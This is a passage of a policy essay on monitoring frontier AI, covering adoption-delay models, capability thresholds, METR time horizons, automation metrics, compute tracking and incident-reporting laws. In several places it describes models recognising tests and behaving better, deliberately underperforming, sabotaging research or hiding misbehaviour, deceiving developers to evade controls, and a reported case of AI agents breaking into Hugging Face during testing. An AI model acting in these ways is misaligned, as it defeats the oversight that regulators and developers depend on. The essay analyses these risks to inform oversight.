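One numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have switched can't switch back. In each affected sector, the damage is between one and five times the sector's output. By Bayes's rule, 20 uneventful years reduce the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent, and 40 years reduce it to about 3 per cent. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, but if it improves by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60.

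A better technology should take longer to adopt for two reasons. It does more damage if it goes wrong, and when the economy is going to grow quickly, most of its wealth lies in the future, so a short delay sacrifices only a small part of the total. By their formula, the first sectors should still adopt the faster technology earlier, after about 9 years compared with 18 for the slower one.

The 60-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that the damage never ends. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4 per cent a year, while the damage grows with the new technology by 3.8 per cent. The present value of each year's damage shrinks by only 0.2 per cent a year, so permanent damage counts as much as 500 years of damage at today's level. With the slower technology, the equivalent is about 71 years. If people could repair the damage within a few decades, the case for such a long delay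 would be much weaker. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement favours faster adoption. They acknowledge that quick adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

Their argument for some regulation depends less on these numbers. Firms that bear only part of the harm will adopt the technology too early, and perhaps in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by letting firms in the less dangerous sectors decide for themselves when to adopt it, while barring adoption in the other sectors until a later date. The government would then monitor some uses of AI while holding back others.

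### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people can learn about both by using it and by waiting. The firm that controls the technology can expand it but never shrink it. The firm may know more than the government, and it may gain more than society does if things go well or suffer less if they go badly.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee. At each date, the government works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows so far, and forbids the firm to go further. If the firm privately learns something alarming, it may choose to go more slowly, and they show that this never leaves society worse off on average. They also show that, among rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the government would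 never have reason to abandon later.

The limit would be useless without monitoring because it moves only when the government learns something. The guarantee holds even if the government is ignorant about the firm, but to set the limit, the government still needs to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much damage it would do at each scale.

Delay can also give people time to make a technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan studies whether a government could promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than a year. Gan takes most of the figures from the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways of slowing AI development. Without safety research, the final model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. A company that put all its compute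 into safety research would need about 17 months to reduce the danger to the cap. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay gives the company 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes (17 ÷ 30), nobody could keep both promises.

One schedule that starts with a period devoted entirely to safety research keeps both promises, even if that research is somewhat less productive than Gan assumes. The chance of catastrophe is then 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if the company develops AI at full speed. Both percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. It is safer to conclude that the value of a pause depends on what people do during it.

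### When the numbers run out

In *Irreversibility* (2010), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes two meanings that are more useful. One is the loss of flexibility that Arrow and Fisher studied. The other is the loss of something distinctive or unique, which people can't make up for with more of something else.

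In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle" for the loss of flexibility, under which a society pays a premium to freeze the status quo while it learns more. He argues that this makes sense in many settings. In the two-period example, the premium should be no more than the expected harm that monitoring would fail to prevent, or p(1 − q)L. With damage of 100, the government should give up at most 10 to wait if monitoring works half the time, and at most 2 if it works 90 per cent of the time.

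Sunstein's other meaning is harder to fit into the example, which measures benefits and damage on the same scale. Acemoglu and Lensman make a similar assumption when they subtract damage from output, and they note that it may not hold if the harm is human extinction. They cite the economist Chad Jones, who found that the right decision about such a risk depends greatly on how quickly people's satisfaction levels off as they get richer. If it levels off quickly, no amount of growth can justify more than a small risk of extinction.

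Even when one scale will do, the answer depends on probabilities that nobody knows. This is how reliable monitoring has to be in the two-period example, with b still at 10, before it beats waiting:

| Chance that the system is harmful | Damage of 100 | Damage of 1,000 | Damage of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 per cent | 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 20 per cent | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
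| 50 per cent | 80% | 98% | 99.8% |

Forecasters whose estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ by a factor of ten could disagree about whether fairly good monitoring is enough, even if they agreed on everything else. If the potential damage is very large, though, they would all require almost perfect monitoring.

If holding back is completely safe and L has no upper limit, the required q approaches 1, and any chance of failure seems to rule out monitored release. Now suppose that holding back also carries a chance h of an equally bad catastrophe, for instance because a less careful rival builds the system first. When the damage is large enough, the ordinary benefits hardly matter, and the government should choose whichever policy makes catastrophe less likely. Monitored release is then better if p(1 − q) is less than h, which means that q has to exceed 1 − h/p. If p is 20 per cent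 and h is 5 per cent, monitoring has to work more than 75 per cent of the time, however large the damage. If h is as high as p, even poor monitoring is better than holding back. The size of h depends partly on whether rivals would carry on, which is disputed.

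## What could be measured to see it coming?

Monitoring can prevent damage only if somebody sees the danger in time. A useful indicator therefore has to change early enough for people to act, and they have to be able to measure it well enough to tell a real change from noise. A count of deaths caused by AI might be fairly reliable, but it would come too late. Experts may become worried earlier, but their fears vary too much from one expert to the next to serve as a measurement.

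### How nuclear inspectors do it

Nuclear inspectors have the most developed system of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly turn material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on how much of the isotope uranium-235 the material contains. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) and 75 kg in less enriched uranium, which somebody would have to enrich further.

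The agency also estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a country would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Compounds, unused fuel mixtures or scrap containing them | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Less enriched uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months |

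These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the country already has every factory it needs, has tested the processes and has built the rest of the bomb. They also leave out the time it would take to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

Inspectors then have to check often enough to notice a theft before the conversion is complete. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, though the IAEA may accept longer where it has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) confirms that the agency's "timeliness goal" for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium is one month. A country that started with uranium metal could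 make the parts in 10 days, so inspectors could meet their goal and still arrive too late to stop it.

In Iran, inspectors have missed the goal by more than a year. When Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At that level it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The inspectors left, and Iran then suspended cooperation. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, called verification of the material "long overdue" and could not say where the stockpile was. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported in November 2026 that this was still true. The inspectors knew what to measure and how often, but they did not have access.

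Working backwards from the harm transfers well to AI. Someone with a warehouse full of smuggled chips still has to train a model, which may take months, so a government that checks on chips every few months might be checking often enough. But someone who has stolen a finished model can run it almost immediately, so a company that checks for stolen weights every few months certainly isn't checking often enough.

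The numbers are much harder to transfer from nuclear weapons to AI. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires, and the amount doesn't shrink from year to year. Nobody knows what level of ability would make an AI system catastrophic, and the compute needed to reach any given level keeps falling.

### How early does the warning have to come?

Suppose a government knows the level at which some capability becomes dangerous. Testers take three months to measure a new model, the company and the government take two more to report and check the result, and the government takes another six to respond. The capability keeps growing during those 11 months. If it doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over a total delay of T months. The early-warning threshold has to be lower than the dangerous level by at least that factor.

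| Doubling time | Doublings in 11 months | How far the threshold must be below the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 | 3 times |
| 4 months | 2.75 | 6.7 times |
| 89 days | 3.8 | 13.5 times |

A government that underestimates the growth rate can lose most of its warning time. If officials expect a capability to double every seven months, they will set the threshold at a third of the danger level. If it actually doubles every four months, it will reach the danger level 6.3 months after crossing the threshold. Measuring and reporting take five of those months, leaving about five and a half weeks for a response that takes six months.

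Measurement error further widens the gap between the threshold and the danger level. If a reading could be half the true value, the threshold has to be halved, to about 1/13.5 of the danger level assuming a four-month doubling time.

Thresholds this low are hard to defend politically, because when the alarm goes off, the best system has only a small fraction of the dangerous ability and its developer can truthfully say that it is harmless. A faster response would allow a higher threshold. If the government prepared its response in advance and needed only two months instead of six, the threshold could be 3.4 times below the danger level instead of 6.7.

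### METR's time horizon

The capability measure that best fits this arithmetic is the 50 per cent time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

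METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. It then has each AI model attempt every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

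P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

P(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and k sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is always shorter, and is a quarter of h if k is 1.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

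In the original paper, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. To leave time for the 11-month response, the threshold would have to be 3 times below the danger level if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 13.5 times below it if the horizon doubles every 89 days.

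But the measure is failing at the top of the scale. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer. METR has to extend the curve beyond its data to estimate the horizon of a model that completes nearly all the tasks.

A simplified example shows how unstable this is. Suppose the longest tasks in a test are ten tasks of 16 hours each, that k is 1, and that nothing else affects the estimate. If a model completes eight of the ten, its odds of success are 4 to 1 and its horizon is 4 × 16 = 64 hours. If it completes nine, the odds are 9 to 1 and the horizon is 144 hours. METR uses all its tasks, so its real estimates are steadier than this, but a few lucky or unlucky results still matter far more at the top of the scale. The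 lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. One approach in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this would cut the horizons of frontier models by about 30 per cent, but METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

This affects whether the horizon can work as an early warning. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. With a four-month doubling time and an 11-month response, the warning threshold should be 24 hours, which is longer than METR can measure reliably. With an 89-day doubling time, it should be about 12 hours. METR can measure that, but its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours, so the alarm would have gone off by May 2026. METR acknowledges that it needs longer tasks. Its *Progress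 Report* (2026), which covers the previous winter, describes its recently expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

There are also doubts about what the horizon measures. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. Horizons also vary widely by type of task. METR (2026) reports that they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Software tasks are a reasonable place to look for signs of AI R&D automation, but they are much less informative about persuasion, which features in several accounts of how people might lose control.

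*How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that in 2025 the leading models' horizons fell between one and four hours, a range for which METR had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could train its models on similar problems, even by accident. A reader replied that the six-year trend, which also appears in other data sets, doesn't depend on those few tasks. The reader is probably right about the trend, but a threshold compares one model's score with a fixed number, and a score in this range depends heavily on the 14 tasks.

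METR doesn't test every model. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR warns against treating its published results as a complete record of the most capable models. When it last updated its list, it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

### Fourteen measures of automated research

A time horizon measures what a model can do in a test. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track what AI is doing inside the companies that build it. The metrics cover how much of AI R&D is automated, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work.

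| Metric | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | How well AI does research tasks, such as repeating published experiments | Real research is messier, and models soon reach the top score |
| 2. Comparison with people | How AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks | Expensive, and depends on which people take part |
| 3. Sabotage drills | How often a company's safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage its research | Doesn't show whether an AI would try this unprompted |
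| 4. Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, sabotage or exploit loopholes | Models may behave better when they recognise a test |
| 5. Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Doesn't show what caused the fall |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much researchers say AI speeds up each kind of work | People misjudge their own productivity |
| 7. Major decisions | How far AI influences decisions such as starting a training run | Staff may understate it |
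| 8. Researchers' time | The hours spent on each activity, recorded by software | Privacy, and hours don't measure results |
| 9. Defects | The share of AI-produced work with errors, and how long people take to find them | Some errors escape notice |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Successful concealment goes uncounted |
| 11. Staff numbers | How many researchers a company has, and how widely their performance varies | Companies hire and fire for other reasons |
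| 12. Use of compute | The split between training, experiments, internal AI work and customers | Companies classify work differently |
| 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all R&D spending | Also rises when chips cost more |
| 14. Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

The capital share is one of the easiest measures to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts. If a company spends $600 million on compute for research, $300 million on researchers and $100 million on everything else, its capital share is 60 per cent. As AI takes over work from people, the share should rise. But if chips become 50 per cent more expensive and nothing else changes, the share rises to 69 per cent without any automation.

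This is why Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. More AI involvement in major decisions might be harmless if the AI's work is reliable, but if defects are increasing at the same time, the company has a serious problem.

They admit that many of the metrics are lagging indicators, which measure automation after it has happened. By the time the figures look alarming, there may be much less chance to intervene. Scores on tests of research ability can rise earlier, but nobody can yet use them to forecast real automation precisely.

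How much it matters that a metric changes late depends on the danger. Staff numbers would probably fall only after AI had taken over much of the work, too late to warn of automation. Subversion incidents also come after some automation, but they could still come well before a catastrophe. Of the metrics that are easiest to collect, permission lists may be the most useful, because a company has to let AI start large training runs alone before AI can do so with permission.

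The automated share of research could also mislead an observer, because a small rise in it can bring a large gain in speed. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of research work in almost no time, and people do the remaining 10 per cent as slowly as before. Research is then ten times as fast. If AI takes over half of what remains, the automated share rises only from 90 to 95 per cent, but research becomes twenty times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a last bottleneck, such as choosing the direction of research, could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing the metrics.

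A metric may also stop working because AI has improved. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Early-2025 models slowed them down. In a follow-up, newer models seemed to speed programmers up, but some refused to take part, or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its data showed, and that the method had become unreliable.

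The companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and they could understate automation to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check the figures. They also expect companies to regard some of the most informative ones, including those on compute use, as highly sensitive.

### Counting chips

Developers buy chips and build data centres long before they have a finished model, so compute gives an earlier warning than any test of the model. Officials can also count chips without understanding how a model works. Barnett thinks tracking new chips from the factory would be much easier than finding chips that companies have already sold.

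Training is becoming more efficient, which makes the count harder to interpret. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, the two rates used in the earlier example of untracked clusters. Over an 11-month response, the compute needed would fall by a factor of between 2.7 and 43. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train today, a government would have to start watching at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations on the slow estimate, or 2 × 10²⁵ on the fast one. The lower threshold would cover many more harmless models.

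Measuring training compute also misses some improvements altogether. Developers can make some models more capable by letting them run longer on each problem, and a government that counted only the operations used in training would not see this change. It would also have to track how much compute developers use to run their models, which is one reason to want the twelfth metric on Chan and colleagues' list. Public information about compute use is poor. Chan and colleagues note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing even the compute for their main training runs in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

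Officials can best use compute to decide which models to test while there is still time. It is too crude a measure to show that a particular model is dangerous.

### What a test can't rule out

In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. If a model writes a working computer virus in a test, it can write one. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, and somebody else may find a better method after the model's release.

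A monitoring regime therefore gets much better information from a crossed threshold than from an uncrossed one. This is a problem because a government that lets development continue usually does so because tests found no crossed threshold. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests can reliably forecast the abilities of future models, which an early-warning threshold requires. They still want developers to run tests, but not to rely on them as the main way of keeping AI safe.

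The problem is worse if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to METR, AI systems typically do, and they behave better as a result. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, though it is unsure whether they are feasible, and ways to detect when a model is reasoning about being tested. A capable model might also deliberately do badly in a test of its abilities. Either behaviour is especially harmful in an early-warning system, because the most capable models are probably the best at recognising tests.

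Records of real behaviour partly avoid this problem, since they come from a model's ordinary work and not from tests. But companies have to notice misbehaviour before they can record it, so a fall in recorded incidents could mean that models have become safer or better at hiding what they do.

### Do tipping points give a warning?

All of these indicators require someone to decide what level is dangerous. Ecologists and climate scientists have studied a kind of warning that doesn't depend on such a threshold. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues describe how some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. They call this "critical slowing down".

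A shallow lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser from nearby farms builds up in it, then suddenly turn murky. A storm that stirs up the mud might cloud a healthy lake for a few days. Closer to the tipping point, the plants and animals that keep the water clear are less able to restore it, so the same storm might cloud the lake for weeks, and at the tipping point the lake doesn't recover.

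This leaves traces in the statistics. Let x be the lake's distance from its normal state, measured at regular intervals. A simple model is

xₙ₊₁ = αxₙ + random disturbance

where α is the share of a deviation that remains at the next measurement. If the lake recovers at rate λ and the interval is one unit of time, α = e^(−λ). The variance of x, which measures how widely it fluctuates, is σ² ÷ (1 − α²), where σ² is the variance of the disturbances.

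When λ is 1, only 37 per cent of a deviation remains at the next measurement, and the variance is about 1.2σ². When λ falls to 0.1, 90 per cent remains and the variance is about 5.5σ². The lake fluctuates more widely and each measurement is more like the last, although the storms are no stronger. An observer could notice both changes without knowing where the tipping point is. Scheffer and colleagues point to signs of this slowing in records from before eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past.

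Something similar could happen as people come to depend on AI. In Park and colleagues' equations for the loss of human skill, suppose people are fully competent and delegate almost nothing. If they briefly delegate a little more, the excess shrinks at a rate of γ(1 − K), where K is again the AI's capability and γ is the strength of people's response to it. People therefore return to doing their own work five times more slowly when K is 0.9 than when it is 0.5. A health service could look for this slowdown by recording how long hospital staff take to return to normal speed after each failure of their AI systems. If recovery took longer every year, that would be a useful warning, even if nobody knew exactly when the dependence would become permanent.

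The method fails when a sudden shock causes the change. If somebody empties a tank of poison into a healthy lake, the lake's earlier recoveries from storms give no warning. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is that kind of shock, and the world might be coping well with small AI incidents the day before. Even when change is slow, a large random disturbance can push the system past the point of no return early, as happens in Park and colleagues' simulation.

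Observers also need a long series of measurements, and conditions have to change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover. That is often true of lakes, but probably not of a technology whose abilities double every few months. Fluctuations can also grow for unrelated reasons, such as larger disturbances. Critical slowing down may therefore be worth looking for in gradual dependence on AI, but looking for it can't replace tests of dangerous models.

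### No fire alarm

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any sign will settle the matter. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students alone in the room, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups. Only 10 per cent of students reported it when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

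Yudkowsky's explanation is that people look at one another to decide whether an emergency is real, while trying to appear calm themselves. A fire alarm is weak evidence of fire, since most alarms are false. But when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AGI will have no equivalent. He expects there to be signs that AGI is coming, but no point at which it becomes embarrassing to say that it is still far away.

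He also argues that even the people building a technology may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of AI experts to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. The panelists had readily said that AGI was decades away, but they responded to this question with silence, then a couple of tentative answers.

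Yudkowsky chose cases in which the technology arrived early. They show that experts can be badly wrong about timing, but not that warning is impossible. The experiment better supports his main point, that more evidence won't necessarily make a group act. It also suggests that developers could set early-warning thresholds and agree in advance to act when one is crossed, just as people built fire alarms and agreed to leave when they rang.

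OpenAI's safety framework, as Chan and colleagues describe it, has a "High" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Honest people could disagree about whether a model had reached that level, so somebody would have to decide, and the company has a strong interest in the answer.

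## Who would do the watching, and with what powers?

If AI companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own thresholds, someone else has to do at least some of the monitoring. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, proposes that governments do it. Whittlestone was then at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Clark was at Anthropic.

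### Governments that measure for themselves

Governments manage the economy with regular figures such as the inflation rate. Whittlestone and Clark complained that governments mostly called experts together when a question about AI came up, and that this was too slow. They proposed permanent government teams to measure how AI systems already in use behave and how quickly new abilities arrive. The teams would repeat the measurements often enough to notice changes.

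Whittlestone and Clark used face recognition as one example. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems and found that they performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. IBM, one of the companies whose systems were tested, updated them in response. The next year the American standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant differences. These were occasional checks, and developers change their systems all the time, so Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of results.

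Officials could follow new AI abilities by reading research papers and tracking scores on standard tests. They could also watch which developers were using the most compute, since those developers were likely to build the most capable systems.

Whittlestone and Clark also saw that such a team might fail by producing good figures that never reach the officials who make decisions. They advised starting with small pilot projects, such as a national record of harm caused by AI, that met a clear need in some part of government.

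Governments have since built some of this. Britain and the United States have institutes that test frontier models, mostly by agreement with the developers, and the European Union has an office with legal powers. But Whittlestone and Clark asked for less access than monitoring now requires. In a footnote, they said officials should see only what an ordinary customer could expect to see. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), more than 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. An ordinary customer could not have foreseen that, and also can't see how much of a company's research is done by AI.

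Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments ignored their proposal, companies would release harmful systems that officials had no tools to deal with, surprised lawmakers would legislate in a hurry, and industry would pay for measurement that suited its own interests. Governments ignored only part of the proposal, so 2026 isn't a clean test of the prediction. Still, the American government's sudden controls on Anthropic's models in June look a lot like a hurried reaction. And some of the closest monitoring of any AI company is now of Anthropic, Clark's employer, which helped set the terms.

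### If-then commitments

Whittlestone and Clark wrote much more about collecting measurements than about how to respond to bad ones. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) links measurements to responses. In an if-then commitment, a developer or regulator says in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain protections must be in place, and that development or release will wait until they are. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

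His main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The "tripwire" is the ability to give a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10 per cent. If a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release or keep the model.

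Nobody can test for this ability directly, because the experiment would produce weapons. Testers could instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI, find out where novices most need help, and turn the conversations into quick automated tests. In 2024 most testers simply asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

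Answering these questions is much easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe in this respect, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, making the protections compulsory when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

People who disagree about when the ability will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who thinks it is decades away expects to pay for little more than tests, while someone who thinks it will arrive next year expects the protections to start then. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, noted that this idea is strikingly similar to the "blueprint" that Bommasani and his co-authors proposed in 2024, which would match possible conditions with policy responses.

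Karnofsky doesn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He thinks the method suits a few discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up through many small incidents, so it would do little about gradual disempowerment. He also allows for an escape clause that lets a company abandon its commitment if a rival that has made none is close to building a more capable model. This clause makes the commitment easier to sign, but it also means the commitment could lapse when competition is most intense.

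*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed what looked like deception or misalignment. Models have since done so, and the post concludes that companies should pause now. The argument is weak because anyone can write a condition in hindsight that has already been met. But it shows how people can get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write the condition down early and put somebody other than the developer in charge of it.

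In 2024, Karnofsky thought regulators might be able to write rules based on tested commitments in about two years. By December 2026, some laws required developers to publish their own commitments and keep to them.

### Reports to officials

The simplest way to watch developers is to make them report. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains. Developers would have had to notify the department every quarter if they were training very large models or acquiring very large computing clusters. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) adds that they would have had to confirm when they had nothing to report.

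Biden's order had set the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, reaches 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, it takes about a month. A company could therefore have bought a cluster and finished a reportable training run between two quarterly reports. The proposal dealt with this by also covering activities planned for the next six months, which would have given early warning of such runs.

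When the Commerce Department proposed its reporting rule for AI developers, it had already collected the first answers to a similar mandatory survey, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The government later dropped the rule, but even if it had taken effect, an alarming report would not have triggered any action by itself.

California went further with SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier-model developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. In effect, the company writes its own if-then commitments, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's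 life is in immediate danger. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The summaries could give an early warning, but the incident reports mostly can't because of how the law defines an incident. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so it might not have counted.

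New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. A shorter deadline helps officials contain an incident, but the report still comes after the incident has happened.

### Europe's power to inspect

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office uses these powers to enforce the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can comply. Under the code, a developer has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure,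 and five days after a serious security breach. The theft of weights counts as a breach even if nobody has been hurt, which is a clear improvement on California's definition. But a thief could run the model for most of a week before the AI Office heard about it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But the Commission did not have complete information and had learned of some cases from the press, ECO reports. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

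The Commission might open formal investigations in December or January, according to sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, but publicly it would confirm only the requests for information. Several months after the break-in at Hugging Face, a regulator with some of the strongest powers over AI anywhere was still requesting information. That isn't unusually slow for a regulator, but it suggests that the earlier calculations were not pessimistic in allowing six months for a government to respond.

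A gap in the law also affects how early the AI Office can act. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules to a model during testing, but would apply them if the model escaped and affected the European market. On this reading, Europe can punish a developer after such an escape but has much less power over a dangerous model still in the laboratory. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies even after such an escape.

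### Auditors, and who could order a halt

An audit lets officials rely on somebody other than the developer. Illinois lawmakers have taken up the idea in SB 315, and the main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Two Republican congressmen introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. OpenAI supports it, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

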